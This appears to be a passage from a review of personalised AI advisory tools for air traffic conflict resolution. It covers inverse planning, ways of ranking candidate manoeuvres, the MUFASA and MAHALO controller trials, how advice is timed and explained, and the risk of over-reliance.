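In all these studies, the researchers wrote the reward themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. For a personal model, it might show that a controller will accept two extra miles of flight to avoid a sharp turn. The program could then weigh distance against sharp turns in the same way when it meets a new conflict.

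Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, applied this idea to recorded airport arrivals. Their method is a form of inverse planning, because it relies on a program that plans complete flight paths. The planner looks for the cheapest path, where the cost is the path's length plus penalties for flying in certain places or too close to other aircraft. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

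1. Take a recorded arrival and have the planner find its own path between the same start and end.
2. Compare the places and spacings on the two paths.
3. Raise the cost of whatever the planner's path contains more of than the recorded one, and lower the cost of whatever it contains less of.
4. Repeat with other arrivals until the planned paths resemble the real ones.

The method assumes that the probability of a person choosing a path is proportional to e^(−cost), so people are more likely to choose a lower-cost path but do not always do so. In the crossing example, the two safe turning points, 40 and 20 miles ahead, add 1.2 and 1.6 miles to the flight. If distance were the only cost and these were the only options, a controller would choose the point 40 miles ahead about 60 percent of the time. A controller who instead chose the nearer point 80 percent of the time must assign an additional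 cost to the longer first leg, equal to about 1.8 miles of flight.

The figure of 1.8 miles leaves it unclear what the controller dislikes. The controller might want the aircraft heading back to its exit sooner, or might want to avoid a busy area further along. Both explanations fit the same choices but would lead to different advice in another conflict. Tolstaya and colleagues note that some earlier methods have this ambiguity, because the same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. Varied conflicts can help separate the explanations if the cost function includes the right considerations. If it omits something the controller cares about, such as workload, the method will attribute the effect to other factors that vary with it.

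Inverse planning also needs a planner that can find good paths quickly. Tolstaya and colleagues simplified the search by letting an aircraft turn or change level only in fixed steps every 30 seconds. An advantage of inverse planning is that a developer can inspect the learned costs and compare them with published procedures. The planner can also handle an aircraft that flies differently without relearning the costs, which would be harder for an agent whose networks map conflicts directly to turning points.

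Tolstaya and colleagues replaced a strict ban on unsafe situations with a penalty so that they could learn from data which situations are unsafe. The safety problem remains, because a planner could still accept a small loss of separation in exchange for a shorter path. The minimum separation is already known, so an advisory tool could keep it as a fixed limit and learn only which safe paths are preferred.

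Their recordings also do not identify individual controllers, and arrival paths reflect local procedures as well as personal choices. The interactive conflict solver's data would be better for inferring one person's objectives, because the same controller chose every turning point and could see which alternatives were safe. But the live warning would complicate the inference, because a controller who stopped at the first safe position would appear to value short paths.

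## Turning a personal model into advice

Suppose a personal model predicts that its user would turn the eastbound aircraft in the crossing example 16 degrees right. Before a program can offer that turn as an advisory, it has to confirm that the turn is safe, compare it with other options and choose when to show it. The full process has six steps:

| Step | What the program does | State of development |
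|---|---|---|
| Generate | Produces several candidate resolutions | Works in simulators |
| Check | Rejects candidates that would lose separation | Works in simulators; a fully independent check is still a proposal |
| Rank | Orders the safe candidates by the controller's preferences | Tried in experiments, though some systems rank by general rules |
| Time | Chooses when to show the best candidate | Works in simulators, but without knowing the controller's plans |
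| Display | Shows the advisory, with or without reasons | Works in simulators |
| Record | Saves what the controller did with it | Works in simulators; updating the advice from these records is still a proposal |

### Generating and checking candidates

The set of candidates can be very small. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, built a system that considers four for each conflict: turn either aircraft left or right. It gives each one a cost and proposes the cheapest:

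cost = w₁ × time to the closest point of approach + w₂ × size of the turn + w₃ × distance at the closest point + w₄ × airspeed + w₅ × change in the number of conflicts

The weights, w₁ to w₅, differ for overtaking, crossing and head-on conflicts. The researchers tuned them to reproduce common practice, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. A developer could personalise the ranking by fitting the weights to one controller's recorded choices instead.

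In this formula, a new conflict only worsens a candidate's score, so a candidate that does well on the other terms could still be chosen. The penalty formula in the previous section had a similar weakness. Chen, Ren and colleagues avoid it in *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* by discarding unsafe candidates before comparing the rest. Their program tries turning points on a grid with 5-mile spacing and rejects any path that comes too close to another aircraft. It then weighs delay against robustness, which is higher when the neighbouring points on the grid are also safe. A robust path is more likely to remain clear if the aircraft turns slightly early or late.

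The safety check has to cover the whole manoeuvre, including the return to the route, and every aircraft nearby. It should also be independent of the personal model and of the traffic predictions used to generate the candidate manoeuvres. If the generator and the check use the same faulty wind forecast, the check will approve an unsafe turn that looks safe because of the error. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) lists a redundant safety check among the tasks developers still face. The survey reviews 16 papers on aligning advice with controllers' own decisions and presents no new tool or data.

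### Copying a solution or tuning an optimiser

A personal model can supply the whole solution, as Guleria's does. Alternatively, a developer can keep an optimiser and use the controller's habits to set a few of its parameters, mainly the separation margin, which is the distance the controller likes to leave between two aircraft.

The crossing example shows the difference. If the eastbound aircraft turns right by θ degrees at once and holds its heading, it passes the northbound aircraft at a distance of 53.8 × sin(3.0° + θ/2) miles. After a left turn large enough to pass in front, the distance is 53.8 × sin(θ/2 − 3.0°). Now take four controllers who would all turn the eastbound aircraft but differ in their preferred margin and order of crossing. The optimiser looks for the smallest turn, in whole degrees, that gives each controller's margin:

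| Controller's habit | Copied solution | Optimiser with the controller's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Passes behind, by 6 miles | 7° right | 7° right |
| Passes behind, by 10 miles | 16° right | 16° right |
| Passes in front, by 6 miles | 19° left | 7° right |
| Passes in front, by 10 miles | 28° left | 16° right |

For controllers who turn one aircraft to pass behind the other, the margin alone produces the same advice as a full personal model and takes far less data to estimate. If a controller's margins vary with a standard deviation of 3 miles, 36 recordings give the average to within about half a mile (one standard error). But with the margin alone, controllers who prefer to pass in front would be advised to turn the aircraft in the opposite direction from the one they would choose. An optimiser could take the order of crossing as a second parameter. It also needs a rule for choosing which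 aircraft to turn, because turning the northbound aircraft right by the same angle gives the same distance.

Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, so a turn may match these preferences only approximately. Rounding the 7-degree turn up to 10 would make the aircraft pass 7.5 miles apart, and rounding the 16-degree turn up to 20 would make them pass 12.1 miles apart. A 15-degree turn would leave 9.8 miles, which would probably satisfy a controller who prefers 10. The program can treat a preferred margin as approximate, but not the 5-mile minimum.

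Part of what tuning requires already exists. The optimised model in the MAHALO trial used reinforcement learning to adjust the separation distance of a conflict-solving algorithm and how far ahead it acted. Westin and colleagues gave the model different options in the trial's two simulations. In the first, it aimed for separations of 6.6 and 7.7 miles in the two test conflicts and gave its advice about 20 seconds into the scenario. In the second, it aimed for 10.7 and 10.5 miles and waited at least 96 seconds. They suggest letting controllers tune such parameters, starting with the separation distance because it affected how controllers responded to advice, but they did not build this.

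A single number may be too simple to describe a controller's margin. In *Learning Uncertainty Parameters for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, Degaugue, Gotteland and Durand (2021) note that controllers add distance to the 5-mile minimum because they are unsure how the traffic will develop. Their paper models that uncertainty so that a tool can judge risk as controllers do. Suppose a controller allows for a 5 percent error in the northbound aircraft's speed. That error amounts to 1.9 miles over the 4.75 minutes to the closest point of approach, but only 0.8 miles when two minutes are left. The same controller might therefore want 7 miles in one conflict and 6 in another, and a tool that learned only the average would use the wrong margin in both.

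A developer who chooses the parameters also judges what controllers may reasonably prefer. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* warns that this choice can bias the advice. For example, a developer who makes only the margin adjustable has in effect decided that the order of crossing should not depend on a controller's preference.

### Scoring a compromise

A program can also look for advice between the copied solution and the optimal one. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a 2024 study in which Guleria and colleagues generated candidates between these two solutions and scored each for conformance to the controller and for efficiency. A balancing factor set the weight of each score, and the candidate with the highest total became the "balanced" advisory.

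Suppose a controller would turn the eastbound aircraft 16 degrees right and the optimiser would turn it 7. If the aircraft turns back 40 miles ahead and leaves the area 80 miles ahead, these turns add 3.2 and 0.6 miles to the flight. A 12-degree turn adds 1.8. Let both scores run from 0 to 1, with conformance falling evenly as the turn moves away from 16 degrees and efficiency falling evenly with extra distance:

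| Turn | Conformance | Efficiency | Total, equal weights | Total, 70% on conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7° right | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 12° right | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 16° right | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the compromise scores slightly higher than the other two turns because extra distance grows faster than the angle, so the first few degrees add little. If efficiency fell evenly with the angle, the three turns would tie at equal weights, and one of the extremes would score highest under any other weighting. The scoring scales therefore matter as much as the balancing factor. Scoring a compromise makes little sense when the controller and the optimiser turn in opposite directions, because the turns between theirs may lead straight into the conflict.

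### A strategy library that controllers could amend

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, a program for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. Mallard does not calculate turns. It classifies each conflict by the two aircraft's vertical movements, relative headings and relative speeds, and tries strategies from a ranked list that experts helped to write. The published library begins:

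1. move both aircraft to parallel lanes, if they are head-on at the same level
2. descend one aircraft
3. climb one aircraft, if the lower level is not available
4. separate the aircraft sideways, let them exchange levels, and return them to their routes
5. match their speeds so that one follows the other.

Mallard inserts a strategy into the two aircraft's plans and simulates the whole sector up to an hour ahead. The design calls for simulations with different winds, late pilot responses and lost radio contact. If the change causes a new conflict, the program tries to resolve it, making up to three changes in a row before backtracking to another strategy. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart. If it finds none, it sends both aircraft to free levels and alerts the controller, which the designers count as a failure.

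Because Mallard stops at the first safe plan, the order of the list largely determines its advice. A controller who would rather descend an aircraft than change its lane could ask to have the first two entries swapped and see exactly what had changed, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

Mallard's designers have built its core components and tested them in a few simplified scenarios. UK controllers and instructors who went through examples found the reasoning familiar and suggested changes to the ranking. The designers propose to amend the library systematically but have not yet done so. Controllers would watch Mallard's solutions and either accept them or offer alternatives, and the designers would use their responses to add strategies, reorder them or note when each one applies. The aim is to improve the shared library. Giving each controller a separate list would be a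 further step, and someone would have to decide which entries an individual may change.

A readable library also depends on what controllers can put into words. In the 2015 study of repeated conflicts, participants' stated preferences did not match what they did in the simulator. Recordings could help by showing, for example, that a controller who ranks descents first usually has aircraft change lanes instead.

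### Choosing the moment

Good advice can still be badly timed. IJtsma and colleagues tested a system that gave no advice until a participant's own instructions had made the traffic harder to manage. The system counted the pairs of aircraft that were due to lose separation within five minutes. If an instruction increased that number by more than the best of the program's four candidates would have, the system recorded a "self-complicating" decision. Advisories began after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, and new ones could appear for 30 seconds. Another run had no advisories.

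The 18 participants were university students and staff with some air traffic control coursework, and the researchers excluded two whose performance was much worse than the others'. Each run lasted 15 minutes at double speed, with nine planned conflicts and about 11 aircraft in the sector at a time. When one self-complicating decision was enough to trigger advice:

- support was active for 24 percent of the run
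- participants created about eight additional conflicts on average, significantly fewer than without support, while the program working alone created three
- there were fewer short-term conflict alerts than in any of the other conditions.

Across all runs with support, participants accepted about 85 percent of the advisories. The only loss of separation in the experiment came after a participant rejected an advisory.

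Earlier advice therefore made the simulated traffic safer, but it did not significantly reduce workload. Participants rated mental demand slightly lower and frustration higher with early support. The researchers report no significant test result for frustration, so the best evidence for it is the participants' comments. Many complained that the advice interfered with their own plans. They often knowingly created a conflict to solve a more urgent one, intending to turn one of the aircraft again later, but the system counted this as a mistake.

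A personal model that predicted a controller's next few instructions, not just the first, could help tell plans from mistakes. IJtsma and colleagues expect this to be harder with professionals, whose plans are probably more elaborate. They conclude that unless a system can infer such plans better, it may be wiser to help controllers see the traffic clearly and leave the decisions to them.

The controller also needs time to read an advisory and call the pilot. Chen and colleagues build this delay into the advice by reserving 2.76 seconds for the controller's review and 17.74 seconds for each of two radio calls, one for the turn and one for the return. Their program keeps these periods from overlapping because a controller can do only one of these tasks at a time.

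After a 20.5-second delay for one review and one call, the 5-degree right turn in the crossing example would leave just 5.0 miles of separation instead of 5.2. The review time comes from research on controllers' reaction times and seems short for judging an unfamiliar proposal. If the review took 15 seconds, the time IJtsma's participants were given to answer, the aircraft would lose separation even with the same turn.

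Chen and colleagues tested the method only in fast simulations, with computer-generated delays in place of people. The method resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which they describe as twice the highest density in real operations. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3 percent lower than when the controller's time was ignored. The reserved periods filled up to 79.8 percent of the controller's time, although the simulated tasks took less than 49.1 percent. Recordings of how long each controller takes to answer could replace the fixed allowance, but Chen and colleagues instead propose reassigning reserved time when a task ends early.

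Advice also goes out of date. If the controller in the crossing example waits a minute, the right turn needed grows from 7 to 9 degrees for a 6-mile margin, and from 16 to 20 degrees for a 10-mile margin. Chen's program updates its proposals every five seconds, but according to the 2025 survey, methods for personalised advice typically produce one fixed solution.

### Showing the advice and recording the answer

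In the MAHALO trial, the simplest display showed an advisory as a line along the proposed heading. Another added the solution space diagram, and the most detailed also explained the solution in text, including its target distance. Mallard's designers propose a minimal display for live work, showing planned paths, upcoming instructions and conflict alerts. Controllers could open a more detailed view to see which strategy the program had chosen and why. Prototypes of both exist, but the designers have not yet tested how well they work for controllers.

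The trial recorded more than whether a controller accepted or rejected the advice. Each kind of response could teach a personal model something different:

| Response | What the controller did | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Used the advisory as given | The solution was good enough |
| Nudge | Kept the direction but altered the heading slightly | The preferred margin |
| Adjust | Turned the same aircraft the other way | The preferred order of crossing |
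| Change | Changed the same aircraft's level instead | A preference for level changes |
| Reject | Declined the advisory and could instruct the other aircraft | Possibly a different choice of aircraft |

If a controller receives the 7-degree turn and increases it to 12 degrees, the distance at the closest point of approach rises from 6.1 to 8.4 miles. A system that recorded only acceptance would miss the adjustment. The response options also limit what a model can learn. The trial's first simulation had no "reject" button, so controllers could not show that they would have preferred to instruct the other aircraft.

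Westin and colleagues used these records to evaluate the advice, not to update the models. IJtsma and colleagues suggest that a system could learn from repeated responses through reinforcement learning. A developer who tried this would need to distinguish silence from agreement. IJtsma and colleagues report that their system carried out an advisory automatically if the participant did not answer within 15 seconds, so a participant who was busy with other aircraft might have let the time run out without reading the advisory.

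## Whether controllers accept advice modelled on themselves

Two European projects have offered controllers advice in their own style and recorded how they responded. In MUFASA, controllers accepted their own disguised solutions more often than a colleague's. MAHALO compared personalised advice with advice from a group model and an optimised model, and the controllers' preference varied between conflicts.

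### Disguised replays at Shannon

MUFASA began in 2011 to test whether controllers would accept advice from a program that solved conflicts exactly as they did. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported that 16 professional controllers responded more favourably to such advice. Twelve worked en-route positions at Shannon, three were finishing their training for such positions, and one worked in the tower. The group averaged two and a half years' experience. Westin's 2017 thesis gives the full method and figures.

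The experiment took four weeks:

1. In the first week, each controller resolved conflicts without advice in 16 two-minute runs. These used four traffic scenarios, each in four versions that the researchers had rotated and given new waypoint names.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories.
3. In the fourth week, the controllers worked through the scenarios again, now with advice from what they took to be a conflict-solving program.

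Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict, and the other half replayed the solution of a colleague who had chosen a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction. Both kinds were safe. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

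Each advisory appeared on the aircraft's solution space diagram with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The traffic ran at four times normal speed, so those 15 seconds covered a minute of flight. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
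| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. Controllers responded faster to their own solutions whether they accepted or rejected them, so the time saved did not come only from accepting more of them.

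The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advice matched the controller's own solution or a colleague's. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0 percent in the quieter ones, perhaps because they had less time to look for an alternative. But the busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which may explain some of the gap. This does not affect the comparison between own and colleagues' solutions, because both kinds of advice appeared in every scenario.

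The controllers still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, gives 61 rejections among 256 replays (23.8 percent). Westin's thesis gives 64 (25 percent), which fits its total of 337 acceptances among 512 advisories. The figure of 512 is puzzling, because 16 controllers with 16 assisted runs each would have seen only 256 advisories. The experiment also compared two rules for unanswered advisories, which either lapsed or took effect automatically, so each controller may have seen every scenario twice. The choice of rule made no detectable difference.

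### A best case for personal advice

The researchers replayed controllers' recorded solutions because they could not build a program that reliably solved conflicts as a particular person would. According to an article in Leonardo Times, any attempt would certainly have failed. Replays also made the comparison cleaner. An unreliable model can put controllers off, but here every advisory was safe and the main difference was whose solution it was. If controllers had accepted their own solutions no more often than a colleague's, there would have been little reason to build personal models.

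However, a replay needs no prediction, while a working model will sometimes predict its user wrongly. Suppose controllers accept a correct prediction as often as a replay and a wrong one as often as a colleague's solution. If the model is right in a share m of cases, the expected acceptance rate is

56.6% + 18.4% × m

In the 2015 study of repeated conflicts, the personal model correctly predicted whether a participant would pass behind or in front 70 percent of the time, and the group model 59 percent. At those rates, the formula gives acceptance of 69.5 percent for the personal model and 67.5 percent for the group model. This reduces the personal model's advantage from 18 percentage points to two. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 advisories of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small.

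These figures are rough because they rest on one choice in one conflict, but they show why the Shannon result cannot replace a comparison between personal and group models. The researchers deliberately chose colleagues' solutions that differed from the controller's own, while a group model would often propose the solution the controller already wanted.

### Distrust of machines, and unclear displays

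The 2015 follow-up used the same symmetrical conflict to test whether inconsistency, distrust of advice from a machine, or difficulty understanding the displayed advice explained these rejections.

Five experienced approach controllers took part in the experiment on distrust. Each received four advisories, two presented as coming from another controller and two as coming from automation. In each pair, one advisory matched the controller's own style and the other matched a colleague's. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The rejected one matched the controller's own style and was presented as coming from automation. With so few rejections, the experiment could not show whether the stated source or the match in style affected acceptance.

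Two of the five also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, so the 95 percent acceptance rate overstates how much they liked the advice. Westin and colleagues also quote a participant who commented, "Had no reason to distrust them."

The questionnaires showed a slight preference for the human source. When asked which source's solutions were more like their own, the controllers leaned towards the human by 19 percent on average, although both sources had offered the same solutions. This suggests that ratings of similarity can depend on more than the solution itself, but the evidence is weak because two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout.

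Nine trainees took part in the display experiment. One version of the solution space diagram showed only the headings open to an aircraft at its present speed. The other showed every available speed at once, which made it easier to see which aircraft was causing a conflict. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style (77.8 percent) and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's (66.7 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. If each response is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 18 points in favour of the colleague's style to 40 points in favour of the trainee's own.

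Westin and colleagues write that they replicated the Shannon result. Their difference is in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to confirm or contradict the earlier finding. The advice may also have matched the trainees less closely than the replays had matched the Shannon controllers, because the researchers based it on an average of each person's four solutions. They had recorded those solutions with the simpler display, and some trainees used speed changes more with the fuller one, so advice based on their earlier turns may no longer have suited them.

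The trainees said the fuller display made the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of advisories with either display. MAHALO later tested more detailed explanations, with a similar outcome.

### How MAHALO compared three kinds of advice

MAHALO gave each controller personal, group and optimised advice on the same conflicts. The controllers were experienced, averaging 21 years in the job in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. The recording session had 36 conflicts. The Italian controllers returned six weeks after that session, and the Swedish controllers returned after four weeks.

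In the main trial, an automated agent did the sector's routine work, such as accepting flights and handing them over. When it detected the planned conflict, it proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft. The controller could accept or alter the advice, and in Sweden could also reject it. The simulation then paused while the controller rated the advice for agreement, similarity to their own solution and ease of understanding.

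Controllers saw two conflicts, with crossing angles of 68 and 134 degrees. Each appeared nine times, once for every combination of the three models and three levels of explanation. The levels ranged from a bare heading line to a diagram with a written reason. Each controller therefore responded to 18 advisories.

The project's publications disagree about how many controllers took part:

| Source | Number of controllers |
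|---|---|
| Bonelli and colleagues | 20 in Italy and Sweden's 16, or 36 in all |
| Linköping University | 36 |
| Cocchioni and colleagues | 35 in the summary, 36 in the text |
| Westin and colleagues | 34 took part; 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden analysed |

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, reports groups of 20 and 16 controllers. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) confirms that 16 controllers took part at Malmö. A Linköping University project page also gives the total of 36. This total is consistent with the training data for the group models, because at 36 conflicts per controller, 20 controllers give 720 resolutions and 36 give 1,296.

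The most likely explanation is that 36 controllers made recordings and 34 completed the trial. Westin and colleagues then excluded two because of faulty data, which left the 32 in their analysis. The figure of 35 that Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* matches none of these counts and may be a mistake.

### A preference that reversed

Optimised advice did best in one of the Italian conflicts, while personal advice did well in both Swedish ones:

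| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that controllers usually took unchanged | Optimised | No significant difference | Personal | Personal and group |
| Advice with the highest agreement | Optimised | Depended on the explanation | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Average change to the passing distance: personal advice | 1.6 miles | No significant difference | 0.7 miles | Smaller than for optimised |
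| Group advice | 1.5 miles | No significant difference | 1.5 miles | Smaller than for optimised |
| Optimised advice | 0.5 miles | No significant difference | 2.0 miles | Largest |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was, although the optimised model was built without any controller's recordings. In the second, workload ratings rose slightly as the advice became less personal, but no two models differed significantly.

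The Swedish results are more favourable to personal advice. In the 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed with it more than with group advice and responded to it faster. In the 134-degree conflict, they agreed with it more than with optimised advice and altered the passing distance less.

The case for a personal model over a group model is weaker than the case for matching the user in some way. Agreement was significantly higher for personal advice than for group advice in only one of the four conflicts. For acceptance, Westin and colleagues compared each pair of models at each level of explanation. Only two differences met their threshold, both between group and optimised advice, and they were in opposite directions. Each comparison had only 18 responses per model in Italy and 14 in Sweden, so the trial could have missed a moderate advantage.

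### Two different optimised models

The Italian and Swedish controllers received different optimised advice, so the reversal does not show that only the Italian controllers like optimised advice. The Italian version proposed turns of about 15 degrees, with narrower margins and much earlier timing than the Swedish one.

A late proposal with a wide margin will always be more disruptive than an early one with a narrow margin. Suppose two aircraft at 480 knots are five minutes from a collision, on tracks that cross at 68 degrees. One of them has to turn 17 degrees to pass the other at 6.6 miles, the Italian target distance for this angle. The Swedish advice came 76 seconds later than the Italian advice, which is about two and a half minutes of flight because the simulation ran at double speed. With about two and a half minutes left, the same distance needs a turn of 34 degrees, and the Swedish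 target of 10.7 miles needs 57 degrees. The actual turns in the simulation depended on the traffic.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes optimised paths as often looking erratic or robotic to controllers, which reduces trust. A single early turn of 15 degrees looks much more like an ordinary instruction. The Italian result therefore suggests that an optimised model can do well when its output is this simple, but it is not evidence about optimised paths with many small turns.

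Other conditions differed between the countries. The Swedish group model was trained on recordings from both countries, and the Italian one only on Italian recordings. Only the Swedish controllers had the reject button. Researchers would have to use the same models and options in both countries before they could attribute the reversal to the controllers.

### How closely the margin fits

Westin and colleagues next asked whether responses to the optimised advice depended on each controller's preferred separation margin. For each conflict, they compared the average distance a controller had left between aircraft in the recording session with the distance the optimised advisory aimed for. They then split the controllers at each site into two halves according to how close these distances were.

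The closer half generally responded better. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in that half kept the proposed distance exactly, while the typical controller in the farther half changed it by 2.6 miles. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the corresponding changes were 1.1 miles in the closer half and 3.2 miles in the farther half.

This analysis covered seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts, for a total of 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer half. If the margin made no difference, about four would have been significant by chance, probably in both directions. The measures are related to one another, so this is weaker evidence than 84 separate tests would provide, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. It is also better evidence than the similarity ratings, because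 the researchers measured the margins weeks before the controllers saw any advice.

The margin explains much of the variation between controllers but not all of the reversal between countries. In the 68-degree conflict, the median mismatch with the optimised target was about 2.4 miles in Italy and 2.5 miles in Sweden, yet the Italians changed the optimised distance by only 0.5 miles on average and the Swedes by 2.0.

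The direction of the mismatch may matter as well as its size. The Italian advice left less room than most of the personal models did, while the Swedish advice left more. A controller who usually leaves 9 miles might accept 6.6 because it is safe and shortens the detour, but see no reason to send an aircraft further out of its way to leave 10.7. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, both halves tended to reduce the proposed distance, which fits this explanation. The Italian advice also came much earlier, which could have had the same effect.

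### Why more explanation did not raise acceptance

Explaining the reason for an advisory had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, although the researchers had expected explanations to make them more favourable. Where responses shifted, they tended to become less favourable.

The added information was mainly about the passing distance, which made it easier for controllers to notice when they disagreed with an advisory. Suppose an advisory tells a controller to turn the eastbound aircraft in the crossing example 10 degrees right. The turn looks reasonable when shown only as a line. If the text adds that the aircraft will pass 7.5 miles apart, a controller who prefers 10 miles knows at once that the turn is too small and may increase it to about 16 degrees, while one who prefers 7.5 miles has a new reason to accept it.

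The split by margin supports this account. As the explanation became fuller, the closer half's responses to the optimised advice stayed the same or improved, while the farther half's generally worsened. These changes partly cancel out in the average across everyone.

In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the explanations became fuller, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. The fall for personal advice is surprising if the advice matched its user. The personal models may have had the right aircraft and direction but the wrong margin, and the fuller explanations may have made this error visible.

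Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the MAHALO project, points out that a good explanation should lower acceptance of bad advice. MAHALO never gave controllers deliberately faulty advice, so it could not test whether the explanations helped them catch mistakes.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) did examine how controllers diagnose mistakes. Controllers watched two software agents run a simulated sector, with a display of the aircraft each agent considered relevant. They noticed that one agent was allowing for the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. Seeing why the agent was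 too cautious could make a controller less willing to accept its advice but better able to judge it.

An explanation can also leave acceptance unchanged because people do not use it to judge the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users of a scheduling tool valued its explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted its advice about as often and felt no more confident in their decisions. The researchers conclude that users treated the explanations as reassurance. In MAHALO, the opposite shifts in the closer and farther halves suggest that at least some controllers did use the information to judge the advice.

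Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personal advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefit, and that a system that is doing the right thing does not need to explain its advice. Limiting explanation is a reasonable way to save a busy controller's time, but controllers have to judge for themselves whether an advisory is right, and a line on the screen gives them little evidence when it is wrong. The same guidelines recommend letting controllers choose what information they see and when, which would let them check the passing distance if they wanted to.

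### Does personalisation help?

Westin and colleagues conclude that their trial "demonstrated that personalization helps" to make advice more acceptable and easier to work with. The results fit better with CORDIS's more cautious report that personalisation affected controllers' responses "but not in a uniform direction".

There is still a good argument for the researchers' position. Controllers at Shannon preferred their own solutions, the Swedish controllers responded well to personal advice, and people at both sites tended to prefer optimised advice that came close to their usual margin. These results make it likely that controllers respond better to advice that fits how they work, but they do not show that a personal model is the best way to provide it. In the first Italian conflict, advice from a model with no personal data apparently suited controllers better than advice derived from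 their own recordings.

The method used to build the personal advice may explain part of that failure. Each personal advisory was based on only six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they chose, which direction they turned it or how much distance they left. If the distances a controller leaves have a standard deviation of 3 miles, the average of six solutions has a standard error of about 1.2 miles. The advice could therefore easily differ from the distance the controller wanted on the day.

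Each advisory moved only one aircraft, which also limited how closely the advice could match individual controllers. As CORDIS notes, this did not suit those who prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. For some controllers, the personal advisory happened to resemble the group or optimised one, so the trial was partly comparing similar advice.

Bonelli and colleagues instead describe the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution. They wrote before the Swedish trial had finished. The later paper describes patterns across repeats, which agrees with Linköping University's account that the researchers used conventional data analysis. Under either description, the advice did not come from a trained personal model. Such a model might estimate a controller's margin better if it had more recordings, so MAHALO gives no reliable estimate of how much one would help.

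The trial does not fully support two claims in the guidelines from Cocchioni and colleagues: that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system, and that advice shaped by a group's preferences brings no added benefit. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, group advice had significantly higher agreement than optimised advice and did about as well as personal advice. A developer with limited recordings could reasonably start with a group model.

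Another of their guidelines is easier to reconcile with the results. Under it, a system should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against those preferences. This approach would have kept the early 15-degree turns that the Italian controllers liked and given the Swedish controllers a narrower margin.

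## Over-reliance on advice that looks familiar

The trials of personalised advice treated acceptance as a main sign of success. But if every advisory is sound, a controller who checks none of them can produce the same record as one who checks each carefully, so a trial can only tell them apart if some of the advice is flawed.

### Acceptance, trust and justified reliance

Acceptance is the controller's act of using an advisory as given. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the tool will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance is the behaviour that follows from that trust. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*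 calls the two possible failures misuse (accepting incorrect advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice).

Over-reliance also depends on how much the controller checks. In the crossing example from the first section, a 10-degree right turn by the eastbound aircraft is safe. A controller who accepts that turn without checking for other aircraft in the way has still relied on the tool too much, because with the same habit they would also accept an unsafe turn.

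Trust ratings can be poor predictors of whether people follow bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists made little use of AI advice and relied more on correct than on incorrect advice.

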